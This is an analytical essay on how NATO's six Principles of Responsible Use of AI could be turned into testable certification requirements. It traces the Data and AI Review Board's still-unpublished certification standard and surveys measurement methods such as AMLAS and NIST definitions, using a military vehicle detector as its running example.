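# Turning NATO's 2021 Principles of Responsible Use of AI into Testable Requirements

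## The six principles and what it means to certify an AI system

The NATO Principles of Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence are six short commitments about how the alliance and its member states will develop and use AI. Defence ministers agreed to them on 21 October 2021, together with the alliance's first AI strategy (NATO, 2021). The principles have no legal force of their own. NATO describes them as a "baseline for Allies" that does not change existing national and international obligations, and as the groundwork for "more detailed AI best practices." They apply to every type of AI application, from a program that sorts maintenance requests to one that picks out targets in video. The Data and AI Review Board, which NATO calls the focal point of its efforts to govern AI responsibly, helps put them into practice. The revised strategy, released in July 2024, made implementing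 them a priority (NATO, 2024).

In a line each, the principles are:

- Lawfulness: Allies and NATO develop and use AI in accordance with national and international law, including humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) and human rights law as applicable.
- Responsibility and accountability: people exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and it is clear which humans are responsible.
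- Explainability and traceability: people can understand an AI application to an appropriate degree and can review how it came about.
- Reliability: each application has a defined use and undergoes testing for that use throughout its life.
- Governability: people can notice when a system is going wrong and can step in, for instance by switching it off.
- Bias mitigation: Allies and NATO take steps to minimise unintended bias in applications and data sets.

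Lawfulness and accountability are mostly duties of states and people. Bias mitigation, as worded, is a duty to take steps to reduce bias. Explainability and traceability, reliability, and governability come closer to describing properties that a system either has or lacks, so a tester has something to check.

### What the wording leaves open

Under explainability and traceability, AI applications must be "appropriately understandable and transparent", including through "review methodologies, sources, and procedures". NATO does not specify who must understand them. It could be the operator with seconds to decide, the commander who authorised the mission, or someone investigating afterwards. It is also unclear what that person must understand. *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law* (Liivoja, 2025) compares seven sets of military AI principles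 and finds that they differ on this point. The American text refers to the technology and its development process, the British one to systems and their outputs, and a Political Declaration endorsed by roughly 60 states to "capabilities and limitations". These would require quite different tests. An operator who knows that a vehicle detector misses half the trucks in fog understands its limitations, but may still not know why it marked a particular shed as a truck.

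Humanitarian law offers a partial answer. Liivoja points out that it does not require soldiers to master projectile physics, but it does require constant care to spare civilians, which is hard without knowing what a system can and cannot do. This favours reading "understandable" to mean that users can predict where the system will fail. NATO's wording permits that reading but does not require it.

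Reliability is the principle closest to an engineering requirement, and the only one of the six that mentions certification. Applications must have "explicit, well-defined use cases", and their "safety, security, and robustness" will be "subject to testing and assurance" within those use cases over the whole life cycle, including through "established NATO and/or national certification procedures". Read literally, this requires testing but sets no level of performance, so a system that was tested thoroughly and did badly would still comply. The principle also doesn't specify what the system should be robust against (bad weather, a worn sensor, an enemy who paints patterns on a roof to fool the software) or how much of the testing must be repeated after an update.

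Under governability, a system must allow "appropriate human-machine interaction". It must also be possible to spot unintended consequences in time to avoid them, and to intervene if the system behaves in ways nobody intended, for example by disengaging it or switching it off. The principle sets no time limit for these steps. A ten-second shutdown is fast enough for a logistics planner but too slow for missile defence, and for an aircraft in flight, switching off may be more dangerous than continuing. It is also unclear whether the operator or the software should detect unintended consequences, and "unintended" has a meaning only if someone has written down what was intended. Liivoja gives the example of an AI system that tends to cause friendly fire. Such a system would be a problem for governability even though it breaks no rule of the law of armed conflict, which does not protect soldiers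 from their own side. A legal review alone could therefore approve a system that ought to be rejected.

Some of this vagueness is probably unavoidable. Liivoja suspects that nobody can be more specific about how much human involvement the various principles call for and still produce a statement valid for all AI systems, since so much depends on the system and where it operates. The same seems true of understanding, robustness and control. If so, precise requirements have to be written for each system, and each requirement needs a measure, a threshold, stated conditions and a method of checking to be testable.

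### The American principles of 2020

NATO's wording closely follows the AI principles of the US Department of Defense. The department says it adopted them on 21 February 2020, after 15 months of work by the Defense Innovation Board, an advisory committee. They require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. According to Stanley-Lockman (2021), in *Responsible and Ethical Military AI*, the United States was still the only country with such principles for defence in August 2021, and many allies were working out how far to copy them. NATO's list, adopted two months later, contains all five ideas but recasts "equitable" as bias mitigation and adds lawfulness at the top.

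Small changes of wording matter more for testing. The Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (2020) requires "relevant personnel" to have an appropriate understanding, which at least indicates who must understand the system. The American text also calls for auditable "data sources", where NATO has only "sources", so a developer could argue that NATO's version does not require a record of the training data. For reliability, the American text lists safety, security and effectiveness. NATO replaced effectiveness with robustness, so its list of things to test does not include how well the system does its job. NATO did, however, add references to certification and human-machine interaction.

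The American principles remain in place, but the policy around them has changed. The Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, issued an AI strategy in January 2026 under which "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy orders the removal of "blockers" in areas including test and evaluation and certification, and it creates a monthly board that can waive requirements not set by statute. It does not mention the 2020 principles by name. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review by the audit office of the US Congress, still describes "Responsible AI" as the department's way of implementing them. The change matters for NATO because some allies may set higher thresholds than others for the systems they bring to a coalition. Stanley-Lockman's paper warns that partners may then conclude that they are not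 sharing the risks equally, and that forces may find it harder to operate together. Sharing six principles does not prevent this if each Ally sets its own numerical thresholds for them, or sets none.

### What a learned component is

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data. Take a detector that marks vehicles in aerial video, the kind of work for which the Pentagon set up its Maven project in 2017, as GAO describes it. Nobody has managed to write down, pixel by pixel, the rules for what a truck looks like from above. Developers therefore collect images in which people have marked the vehicles, and they start from a neural network, a long chain of multiplications, additions and simple thresholds with (typically) millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In symbols, the network is a function f_θ that turns an image x into an answer f_θ(x),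 where θ stands for all the parameters together. Training is a search for a θ that makes the average error over n examples small:

(1/n) · [ℓ(f_θ(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f_θ(xₙ), yₙ)]

Here y₁ is the correct answer for image x₁, and ℓ is a penalty that grows as the network's answer gets worse. An algorithm calculates how each parameter affects the penalty, adjusts them all slightly to lower it, and repeats this many thousands of times.

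An engineer checking a conventional altitude warning can find the lines of code that implement the requirement (warn below 150 metres) and read them to see whether they are correct. The detector's code has no equivalent lines. Its arithmetic is much the same whether the network looks for trucks or for tumours. Everything specific to trucks is in θ, where usually no single number represents "truck". The developers specified a set of examples and a penalty, which determine the right answer only for those examples. Testing every possible input is infeasible, because even a greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, can take 256^10,000 forms, a number with more than 24,000 digits.

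A programmer can correct one faulty line in conventional software without changing the rest, but retraining the detector on more snow scenes usually shifts parameters throughout the network and may make it worse in the desert. Test results for one version therefore may not hold for the next. This is hard to reconcile with the Department of War's aim of deploying the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release.

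A customer can still specify a learned component from the outside, by stating what share of vehicles it must find, in which conditions, and how fast it must respond. But there is no layer of design between that specification and the parameters for a reviewer to read, as there is in other software.

### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether it serves its purpose. Suppose the detector's specification requires it to find 95% of vehicles in daylight images taken from 500 to 1,000 metres. Testers verify this by running it on such images, in which they already know where the vehicles are, and counting how many it finds. The detector may pass this test and still fail validation because the unit flies mostly at dusk, or because it raises so many false alarms that the analysts stop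 looking at the screen.

For conventional software, verification can provide much of the evidence for certification, because reviewers can check each level of the design against the level above it. With a learned component, they can do this only down to the component's outer boundary. Beyond that, they have to sample its behaviour, and the value of the sample depends on how closely it resembles real use, which is a question for validation. Machine-learning developers use the word "validation" differently. Their "validation set" is a batch of examples that they hold back during training to tune the model, and a good score on it is weak evidence that the detector is fit for its purpose.

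### Kinds of certificate, and who issues them

Certification is a formal statement, by a body entitled to give it, that something meets a named standard. *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), a technical report from the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, adopts the international definition of what can be assessed, which includes a product, a process, a design, a set of data, a person or an organisation. It defines a requirement just as broadly, as a "need or expectation that is stated", which can be "detailed or general". NATO's phrase "appropriately understandable" already meets that definition, so a certifier could comply with the definitions while applying a requirement that no system could fail. The definitions also allow for a negative outcome, and assessing something against a requirement serves no purpose if nobody can describe what a negative outcome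 would be.

The standards come in two broad types. A process standard sets out how an organisation must develop, document and review a system. It might require the developer of the vehicle detector to record where the images came from, have a second person check the markings and run tests before each release. A product standard sets out what the finished system must do, such as find 95% of vehicles under stated conditions. A developer can meet every clause of the process standard and still deliver a detector that misses nearly all vehicles in snow, if all the images came from a desert. A detector with no paperwork may do well in a test, but there is then little basis for judging whether the next version will too. Some standards fall between the two types, requiring the developer to run a test but letting the developer choose the pass mark.

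European practice partly separates the types of certificate. Bodies that certify management systems, meaning the way an organisation runs itself, work under ISO/IEC 17021-1, while ISO/IEC 17065 covers certification of products, processes and services. CEN-CENELEC identify ISO/IEC 17065 as the preferred standard when outside bodies assess high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act. That law exempts purely military systems, so the example is useful to NATO mainly for its vocabulary. Even that vocabulary can be ambiguous, because the label "certified under 17065" does not specify whether the certifier examined a product or a process.

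Who examines the system also matters. In a self-assessment, the developer, or the project that uses the system, judges its own compliance. Developers know the system best and have the training data, but they have an interest in passing. The customer, an armed force or a NATO agency, knows the mission and bears the consequences of a failure, but it may be under pressure to field something soon and may never see the training data. An independent body has less at stake in the result, but it needs access, which secrecy makes difficult in defence, and someone has to vouch for its competence. In civilian Europe, national accreditation bodies do this by attesting that a certifier meets the standards for its own work. NATO's phrase "NATO and/or national" leaves open who would fill any of these roles.

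Independence also produces no evidence by itself. An outside auditor who reads only the developer's documents knows less about how the detector behaves than a developer who ran it on ten thousand new images, even if we trust the auditor more.

A commander who receives a certified detector wants to know whether it will find vehicles where the unit is going, and what will happen when it misses them. What would the certificate have to be based on for the commander to learn from it how the trained model will behave?

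## The official record of the review board and its certification standard

NATO promised its own standard for certifying AI against the Principles of Responsible Use. The idea goes back to the 2021 strategy, which included "verification, assessment and validation mechanisms" under explainability and traceability. These were to exist at NATO level, national level or both, but the strategy left open who would build them. In October 2022 the alliance created the Data and AI Review Board and made a certification standard its first task. In February 2023 it announced that the standard was due by the end of that year. Since then, the public record contains neither the text of the standard nor an announcement that the board finished it.

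### The mandate of October 2022

In mid-2022, before the board existed, NATO's head of data and AI policy, Nikos Loutas, told a conference in London that the alliance was considering a dedicated board or committee and looking at "both process and technology standards", according to TechInformed's *NATO future conflicts may be won or lost by AI*. He also mentioned test centres, including one in the UK, that could help verify and validate AI applications, and tools that could find bias in a model or stress-test it. Loutas did not define "technology standards" in the remarks TechInformed quoted, but his mention of test centres and stress tests suggests that NATO was at least thinking about requirements for the systems themselves.

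On 13 October 2022 NATO defence ministers agreed to establish the board to govern AI and data across the NATO Enterprise (NATO's own bodies, commands and agencies, but not its members' armed forces). Its first task would be to develop a "user-friendly" certification standard for responsible AI, including quality controls and risk mitigation, to help align new projects with the six principles. In its summary of the mandate, NATO specified that the standard "will be a process standard", building on experience from AI projects, input from NATO bodies, and good practice in companies, universities and civil society. The summary does not include the technology standards that Loutas had mentioned.

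NATO gave no reason for this choice, but the reason may have been practical. NATO was piloting AI in cyber defence, climate change and imagery analysis at the time, and no single measure of performance fits an intrusion detector, a climate model and a program that finds vehicles in aerial pictures. A process standard can cover all three, whereas a product standard would have needed separate thresholds for each and experts to set them.

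Under its mandate, the board should build trust with the public, innovators and the people who will use AI in operations. It should also guide adoption by translating the principles into standards and good practices, so that the NATO Enterprise and the Allies have a common baseline, and provide a forum where they can exchange experience. Each member state nominates one person from government, academia, the private sector or civil society, whose field may be anything from computer science to philosophy.

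In this summary, NATO has the people who run AI systems assess them, rather than the review board. The leads of AI projects "will periodically complete self-assessments on adherence" to the principles. NATO does not mention any testing staff or laboratory, or a power to stop a project. Once the board issues the certification standard, "NATO Enterprise stakeholders" will ensure compliance with it. NATO does not say who those stakeholders are or who would award a certificate.

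Suppose a NATO agency runs the vehicle detector. Its project lead would have to judge whether the detector is "appropriately understandable" and reliable, using principles that contain no thresholds. "Periodically" could mean every three months or every three years, and the assessment could come before or after the developer retrains the network. The summary does not describe what happens if the lead concludes that the detector falls short. A self-assessment can still be useful, because the project lead can usually get the test results and logs. If the form required the share of vehicles missed in snow, somebody would have to measure it. NATO has not made public whether its form requires any numbers.

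The mandate is also narrow. Allies "may choose" to use the board's tools, and the board gives them information for voluntary use. The mandate therefore leaves out most of the alliance's weapons and equipment, since NATO noted in 2025 that the Allies develop capabilities "almost entirely" at national level. If the Dutch army buys a detector for its own drones, the NATO standard would apply only if the Netherlands chose to apply it.

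NATO has also instructed the board that its outputs must not "raise unnecessary barriers to adopting AI at the speed of relevance", which limits how strict the standard can be. Any requirement that a system can fail is a barrier to the systems that fail it, so the limit depends on what counts as unnecessary, and NATO gives no criterion. The same paragraph presents responsible practices as a military advantage because they lead to more reliable and safer systems. On that view, a requirement that keeps out a detector that misses half the trucks is worth the delay. But a project lead under pressure to deliver could cite the instruction against almost any test that takes several months.

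### A deadline at the end of 2023

The board first met on 7 February 2023 and began work on the standard. NATO (2023) described a wider audience for the standard than it had four months earlier, saying it would help "industries and institutions across the Alliance" check that new projects complied with international law and NATO's norms and values. The standard would turn the principles into "concrete checks and balances, notably in terms of governability, traceability and reliability". The nominees present included lawyers, engineers, military personnel and ethics experts, and Finland and Sweden attended as invitees.

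The three principles that NATO singled out are close to the ones that are easiest to test. Explainability, which the 2021 principles pair with traceability, is missing. It may have been left out only because the press notice was short. The omission would also make sense for a process standard, because traceability is largely a matter of keeping records (which images were used in training, who marked them, which version is in the field), and an assessor can check whether the records exist. To check whether operators understand a detector well enough, an assessor would have to test them using it.

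NATO said the standard would apply to data exploitation as well as AI. Data exploitation covers projects that collect, share and analyse data, some of which contain no learned component. A standard that has to fit both a data-sharing portal and a neural network will probably contain few clauses about error rates. The phrase "checks and balances" also suggests this, since it normally describes who can stop whom in an institution. NATO also promised "quality controls", which are closer to testing but could mean anything from a required miss rate to a signature on a form.

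NATO's board had less than eleven months for this work, a short time given that the five American principles alone had taken 15 months. It had to agree on something more detailed among some thirty states, involving NATO's own agencies and outside experts. In 2023, NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Digital transformation* said the board was still developing the standard. It also mentioned subgroups of experts, some from outside NATO, working on tools, standards and knowledge sharing.

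### After the deadline

NATO did not publicly announce the certification standard by the end of 2023. *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO* (Nguyen, 2024), a public presentation given on 23 May 2024 by an adviser on data and AI at NATO headquarters, lists the alliance's policy documents and decisions by year. The list for 2022 includes the creation of the board, and the list for 2023 includes a quantum strategy, a strategy for implementing digital transformation and a plan for a data programme. The certification standard does not appear. This is only modest evidence that the standard was late, because the slide mostly lists high-level policies and a technical standard might not belong there.

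The presentation also adds "assessments" to the description of the board's work. In 2022 the aim was to translate the principles into standards and best practices, and the mandate also included toolkits. By 2024 the aim was "standards, assessments, toolkits and best practices". Nguyen's list of the main challenges of AI for defence includes that it is "still a black box" and that the technology is developing faster than rules and standards. The second point may be the closest NATO has come to officially explaining why the standard is late, although Nguyen was describing defence in general.

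Loutas discussed the board in an interview at the London AI summit in 2024. *NATO's AI strategy focuses on responsible use*, a report by the Turkish agency Anadolu carried by the Philippine News Agency, summarised him as saying that the board provides guidance, sets limits and helps Allies exchange information. The report does not mention a standard. "Sets limits" sounds stronger than anything in the 2022 mandate, but it is a paraphrase, and the report gives no example of a limit.

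Observers outside NATO were cautious too. Herzog and Kunertova (2024), in *NATO and Emerging Technologies*, interviewed senior officials in Brussels and concluded that the alliance's policy documents were a useful starting point but that the hard work was just beginning. They also note that NATO has a reputation for setting technical and operational standards that let allied forces work together, so an AI standard would follow established practice. It is harder to set, though, because two countries can agree on the dimensions of a rifle cartridge and check them with a gauge, but there is no comparable way to measure whether an AI system is "appropriately understandable".

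### The revised strategy of July 2024

At the Washington summit in July 2024, Allied leaders endorsed a revised AI strategy that put more weight on testing. Its desired outcomes include a growing range of "standards, assessment templates, review processes" and other tools for responsible adoption. They also include key elements of what NATO calls an Alliance-wide landscape for testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEV&V), meaning the laboratories, test ranges and people who can do this work.

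The strategy states that NATO "needs to strengthen its understanding" of which testing services exist and how mature they are, how many skilled testers there are, and which bodies can accredit or certify. It adds that Allies and NATO need access to specialised laboratories and test facilities. With that knowledge, NATO would develop "a baseline recommendation of best practices" in TEV&V and in the certification of AI technologies. More than half a year after the standard was due, the alliance was therefore still planning to find out who could certify AI and how to do it well.

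The revised strategy mentions neither the board nor its standard. This does not show that the standard had failed, since NATO may have seen the process standard and the testing landscape as separate projects, one about how organisations work and the other about measuring systems. But if the board had finished a certification standard by then, the strategy would have been an obvious place to mention it, because it asks for good practice in certification.

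One paragraph goes further than the 2022 mandate. NATO wrote that Allied testing facilities "need to be able to determine" whether AI applications can be used safely and in accordance with the principles. This gives testers part of the judgement that the mandate had left to project leads assessing their own work. A laboratory could report how many vehicles the detector found in new images, but the reliability principle sets no pass mark, so the laboratory would also need a document with thresholds, of the kind the board was supposed to write.

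The strategy also distinguishes narrow AI, which performs specific tasks, from frontier or foundation models, which serve many purposes. These multipurpose models are hard to reconcile with the reliability principle, which calls for "explicit, well-defined use cases". Staff might use the same language model to summarise intelligence reports and to draft a logistics plan, and testing the summaries would reveal little about the plan. Possible solutions include approving each use separately or restricting what staff may do with the model. NATO notes that such models involve different risks and levels of complexity, but it does not explain how the principle would apply to them.

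### The test centres

For facilities, the strategy relies on the Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA). This NATO agency runs competitions in which companies develop technology with both civilian and military uses, and gives the winners grants and access to a network of test centres. In March 2024, DIANA expanded that network from 90 test centres to 182, in 28 Allied countries, according to NATO's topic page *Innovation and technology adoption* (2026).

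DIANA has many test centres, but NATO does not state how many of them can test a learned component. DIANA supports many kinds of technology, and a centre that specialises in materials or radios would be of little help with an image detector. Testing the detector requires labelled images that the developer has never seen, ideally from the places where the unit will operate, and such military imagery is often secret. The network's stated purpose is also to support innovators as they develop their products, which is different from independently assessing a finished one. A centre could do both, but a commander who wants to know a product's weaknesses needs a different report from a company paying for help with its prototype.

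### Whether the standard exists

The same NATO page, updated on 8 July 2026, contains a timeline of the alliance's technology policy since December 2019. The February 2023 entry records that the board met to start developing the standard. No later entry mentions its completion, although some cover smaller developments, such as a web portal for an innovation competition with Ukraine and a pilot catalogue of products. The page still lists the board among the NATO committees that support innovation.

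A November 2025 copy of the NATO Library's list of AI news also mentions the start of work on the standard but not its completion. The list is short and omits plenty of NATO news, so it is weaker evidence than the timeline. Together with the 2024 presentation, the interview and the revised strategy, it forms a fairly consistent record in which, for more than three years, NATO has publicly reported starting the standard but not completing it.

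NATO could still have finished the standard and put it into effect without publishing it, because the duty to comply falls on NATO's own bodies, whose staff can read internal documents. But an unpublished standard would poorly serve NATO's other aims for it, since companies cannot design products to meet a text they have not seen, and secrecy would do little for public trust.

Another possibility is that the board turned the work into something looser than a certification standard. The "assessments" in the 2024 presentation, the "assessment templates" in the revised strategy and NATO's silence about a finished standard would all fit that explanation, but the evidence is thin. The difference would matter because certification requires somebody with the authority to refuse to certify a system, whereas an assessment template helps a project lead ask sensible questions about it.

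Little more is publicly known about the board's other work. Its mandate includes toolkits, recommended practices and advice to Allies, and officials have described these functions in general terms. NATO's public documents about the board describe its purpose but do not include a toolkit, a completed assessment or a decision about a particular system. Outsiders can therefore say little about whether the board has changed how NATO buys or uses AI.

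### Badges and test ranges

Meanwhile, NATO has been building another way to vouch for new technology, and it relies much more on tests of actual products. Under the Rapid Adoption Action Plan, which leaders endorsed in June 2025, Allies generally aim to get new products into their forces within 24 months, and to complete testing and integration within 12 months of finding a promising solution. The plan calls for accepting more "acquisition and procedural risks". NATO adds in a single sentence that adoption will follow its values, international law and the Principles of Responsible Use, but the plan does not mention the review board.

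The plan's main device is the NATO Innovation Badge, which would go to products that have passed through activities such as trials at a DIANA test centre or a military exercise, to show how mature and ready they are. NATO calls it a "seal of approval" for suppliers. UK Defence Journal's *The NATO innovation badge* explains that countries should be able to decide to buy a badged product without starting a national evaluation from scratch. The plan also asks Allies to speed up recognition of each other's certification standards, again on a voluntary basis.

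Some of the testing takes place at NATO Innovation Ranges, which individual countries run and share with the others. NATO says companies can use them to produce "credible and transferable evidence" about their products in realistic conditions. In June 2025, six Allies signed a letter of intent to create the network. UK Defence Journal's *NATO races to build counter drone marketplace* reports that 17 companies, four of them Ukrainian, tested drones and counter-drone systems in live conditions during the Latvian range's first campaign in March 2026. Shortly before the second campaign, a senior official told the same publication that NATO planned to award the first badges by September.

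If a counter-drone system misses a small quadcopter in a live trial of this kind, everyone on the range can see the failure. But NATO's plan ties the badges to maturity and readiness, with no criteria for explainability, traceability or governability and no pass marks for performance. A system that detects drones well could earn a badge even if its operators cannot override it quickly enough and nobody can reconstruct its training data afterwards.

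A badge may not predict how a product will perform in other conditions. A detector that did well in Latvia in March may do worse in Turkey in August, or against a type of drone that was not in the trial. The plan provides for "iterative and continuous" testing, so NATO could repeat the trials as a product changes, but it does not specify whether a badge lapses when the supplier retrains the network. If countries are going to base purchases on badges, they will need to know this and the conditions in which each product was tested.

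### The Ankara summit and a system already in use

On 8 July 2026, NATO leaders meeting in Ankara issued a short declaration announcing that the alliance was developing a shared "warfighting cloud" and "adopting powerful AI models". The declaration does not mention responsible use, the review board or a certification standard. Summit declarations leave out most of what an alliance does, so the omission is weak evidence of a change in policy, and NATO has not withdrawn the principles. The leaders also endorsed a package to help new suppliers grow, in which NATO members committed to helping these companies through "existing regulatory frameworks, certification and accreditation pathways", without naming any for AI.

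The International Centre for Defence and Security, a think tank in Estonia, argues that the United States has cast aside many of the concerns that underpinned NATO's AI strategy (ICDS, 2026). European Allies had assumed that American policy, and the AI-enabled weapons they bought from the United States, would continue to comply with the common principles. If that assumption no longer holds, European buyers have less reason to rely on American policy and more need for a standard they can apply themselves.

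NATO's own commands are also using AI beyond pilot projects. Allied Command Operations, which plans and conducts the alliance's operations, uses Maven Smart System NATO, a platform that combines data from many sources to support situational awareness, planning and targeting. In July 2026 DIANA chose ten companies to build AI tools that would add to such platforms. The Brussels Times reports that each company receives €100,000 and that the projects should be ready to demonstrate by December.

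Because a NATO command uses the platform, it belongs to the NATO Enterprise, and the October 2022 commitments apply to its AI. Someone should be completing periodic self-assessments against the six principles, and the project should comply with the certification standard if the board has issued one. Official documents are good evidence of those commitments, but they do not show whether anyone has carried out the assessment, how demanding its questions were, or whether a bad answer ever delayed or changed anything. NATO may have done all this thoroughly and kept it secret. It would have good reason to, since a list of the conditions in which a targeting aid makes mistakes would be valuable to an enemy.

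NATO's commanders still see trust as a problem. At a conference in Izmir in November 2026, Admiral Pierre Vandier, who leads Allied Command Transformation, called trust, including trust in AI agents and decision-making tools, "the most important thing", according to The News International's *NATO warns of security risks as AI transforms modern warfare*. Building trust was the first aim NATO gave the board in 2022. A completed assessment of one real system would help build that trust, even if only people with a clearance could read it, provided it recorded what the testers measured, under which conditions, what result they would have rejected, and what the project did about the failures.

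## Conceptual analysis of how a principle becomes a requirement that can be failed

A certificate is informative only if some detectors would not get one. Somebody therefore has to narrow a phrase such as "safety, security, and robustness" until a test result can contradict it. That takes six decisions: which property the principle refers to, how to measure it, what value is good enough, which operating conditions apply (the range of tasks, environments and inputs for which a system is approved), how testers will check it, and who is responsible for the result. Leaving one out usually makes a failure easier to excuse or ignore. If nobody has stated the conditions, the developer can blame a failure on unusual weather, and if nobody is responsible for the result, a detector can fail and stay in service.

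### From a principle to a number

Safety engineers in civilian fields already have a procedure for the first few steps. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) starts from the whole system and its hazards. Engineers work out how the learned component could contribute to an accident, write a requirement for that component in ordinary language, and then translate the requirement into something they can measure on a model. In the guidance's example, a self-driving car 50 metres from a crossing must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct position. For the model, this becomes the requirement that no box it draws around a pedestrian may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain the whole pedestrian.

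A model can clearly fail the second version. But the rule covers "all bounding boxes produced", so a model that draws no boxes complies with it. Hawkins and colleagues offer the rule only as an illustration, and a real project would add a limit on missed pedestrians. Still, the example shows that the measurable version may leave out the part of the original that people cared about most.

The same steps apply to the vehicle detector. If the hazard is that a patrol drives into an enemy vehicle the detector missed, the property to test is the ability to find vehicles. Testers could count the images in which the detector finds every vehicle, or they could calculate the share of all vehicles it misses. A convoy of 40 trucks in one image would count once under the first measure and 40 times under the second. Plain accuracy would be worse than either, because if only 2% of the images contain a vehicle,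 a detector that never marks anything is right 98% of the time.

The threshold depends on the rest of the system. Hawkins and colleagues note that engineers can set a less strict requirement for a learned component when another sensor or a person backs it up, but must also allow for people trusting automated output too much. A limit of 1% missed vehicles may be stricter than necessary if an analyst also looks at every image, and too lax if nobody does.

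Operating conditions are hard to specify because testers cannot reproduce a condition like "in bad weather". Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, made such conditions measurable for models that recognise cars in photographs. They altered photographs in eight ways, including frost, blur and changes in brightness, and tested about 2,000 people on the results. They scored every kind of alteration as 1 − VIF, where VIF is an existing measure of how much visual information survives and equals 1 if the picture is as good as the original. For frost, they estimated that changes scoring up to 0.84 did not affect people's accuracy. They therefore required a model to be at least as accurate on frosted images within this range as on the originals. They checked 13 existing models against such requirements and found weaknesses that other methods had missed.

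This requirement has a measure, a range of conditions and an automatic check, but its threshold is relative. A model that recognises only half the cars in clear pictures passes if it also recognises half in frosted ones. The requirement would also need an absolute threshold, and testers would still have to show that frost added by software resembles frost on a real lens.

Methods of this kind also cover only some of NATO's principles. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes that safety requirements under AMLAS are always based on the model's performance and robustness. This suits reliability but gives little help in writing requirements for explainability, traceability or governability, which may involve testing an analyst, an archive or an off switch rather than the model.

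### Several properties under one word

In 2022 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a proposal by Emelia Probasco to clarify the vocabulary of the American principles with terms from NIST, the US standards institute. NIST was then drafting a framework for managing AI risk, and its August 2022 draft listed 12 characteristics of trustworthy AI under seven headings. Probasco recommended that the Pentagon adopt six of NIST's terms (accuracy, robustness, transparency, explainability, interpretability and privacy-enhanced), replace "reliable", "governable" and "equitable" with NIST's "reliability", "safe" and "managing bias", and keep only "responsible" and "traceable" as its own.

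The change from "reliable" to "reliability" matters most for testing. NIST's draft defines reliability as performing "as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". Probasco gives the example of a model that recognises 99.99% of mobile missile carriers when new and 98% later. Its errors per 10,000 carriers rise from one to 200, and it may mistake some of the carriers for passenger buses. A single test before delivery would not reveal this decline. She argues that the Pentagon's definition misses the importance of consistency over time and combines safety, security and effectiveness, which engineers have to verify separately.

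NATO's reliability principle also combines several separate properties. A detector can be robust to fog but easy to hack, for example. But the principle does name robustness, which fills a gap that Probasco found in the Pentagon's guidance.

More recent work on AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, supports treating consistency as a separate property. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures reliability separately from task success and reports that it improved only modestly overall across 18 months of model releases. Consistency and predictability needed the most work. A buyer who looked only at success rates could miss these weaknesses.

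Probasco's proposal to replace "governable" with "safe" is less convincing for NATO. NIST's description of safety covers real-time monitoring and the ability to shut a system down, but NATO's governability also includes "appropriate human-machine interaction". A working off switch is of little use if the display doesn't show the operator why to press it. Even with shared definitions, most of the work remains. NIST's definition of reliability, for example, depends on the phrase "as required", and somebody still has to decide what is required.

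### Five choices that come first

In a 2024 article in the journal AI & Society, Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo argue that defence organisations have to make five choices before they can turn principles into guidance. These concern the lifecycle model, the stakeholders, the accountability goals, auditing, and the mechanisms for transparency and traceability. Each choice changes what the vehicle detector would have to do.

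A lifecycle model divides a system's existence into stages and attaches duties to each. *A systems engineering lifecycle approach to responsible AI* (Assaad and Hepworth, 2025) uses four stages for military systems (plan, design, develop and deploy), condensed from nine in an earlier framework. It places testing in the development stage, but deployment includes maintenance, which may include re-certifying the model to catch data drift, a gradual change in the inputs it receives. If a project's lifecycle includes maintenance rather than ending at delivery, the detector has to keep passing instead of passing once, and someone needs a budget for new labelled images every few months.

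The choice of stakeholders determines which errors count. A developer and a buyer might settle on a limit for the overall miss rate. Analysts, who must look at every mark, would ask for a limit on false alarms too. Military lawyers might want a separate limit on missed ambulances, because commanders need to know whether one is near a target. If ambulances make up 0.5% of the vehicles in the test, a detector could miss every one and still meet an overall miss limit of 1%.

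Accountability can have different goals. An armed force that wants to know who is to blame for a mistake needs to record who approved the detector, who set its limits and who decided to fly it in fog. Assaad and Hepworth's approach suits this goal because it requires organisations to assign and document a responsible person for each task and to keep logs and records of key decisions. An armed force that mainly wants to prevent the next mistake needs the images on which the detector failed and the exact version that was running. Ideally it would keep both kinds of record, but a project with limited storage and staff may have to choose, and a traceability requirement written for one purpose may be nearly useless for the other.

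Auditing limits what a requirement can contain. If auditors may only read documents, they can enforce only that the test report exists and that somebody signed it. Auditors who can run the detector on images they chose themselves can enforce a limit on its miss rate. A foreign supplier may be reluctant to give them that access.

Finally, the choice of recording mechanism determines which errors investigators can trace. A drone could save space by storing only the images in which the detector marked something, but a vehicle that the detector missed would leave no record. Investigators could then trace every kind of error except the one that put the patrol in danger. Storing all the images solves this, but it uses more bandwidth and gives an enemy more to find if the drone comes down in enemy-held territory.

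### The European catalogue of metrics

An annex to *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence (TAID)*, a white paper by the TAID Working Group (2025) published by the European Defence Agency, pairs definitions of this kind with metrics. It lists 47 properties, from accuracy to sovereignty, but the metrics entry is "None" for 15 of them, including predictability, usability and certification. Some gaps make sense. Certification, for example, is a procedure and not a quantity. The lack of a metric for predictability is more serious because predictability is close to what a commander wants to know.

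Some definitions would be unusable as requirements. The working group defines robustness as maintaining performance "under any circumstances", whereas NIST's draft refers to "a variety of circumstances". No system could meet the working group's definition, since even a good camera-based detector fails when its lens is covered. A requirement that every system fails, like one that every system passes, can't be used to tell systems apart.

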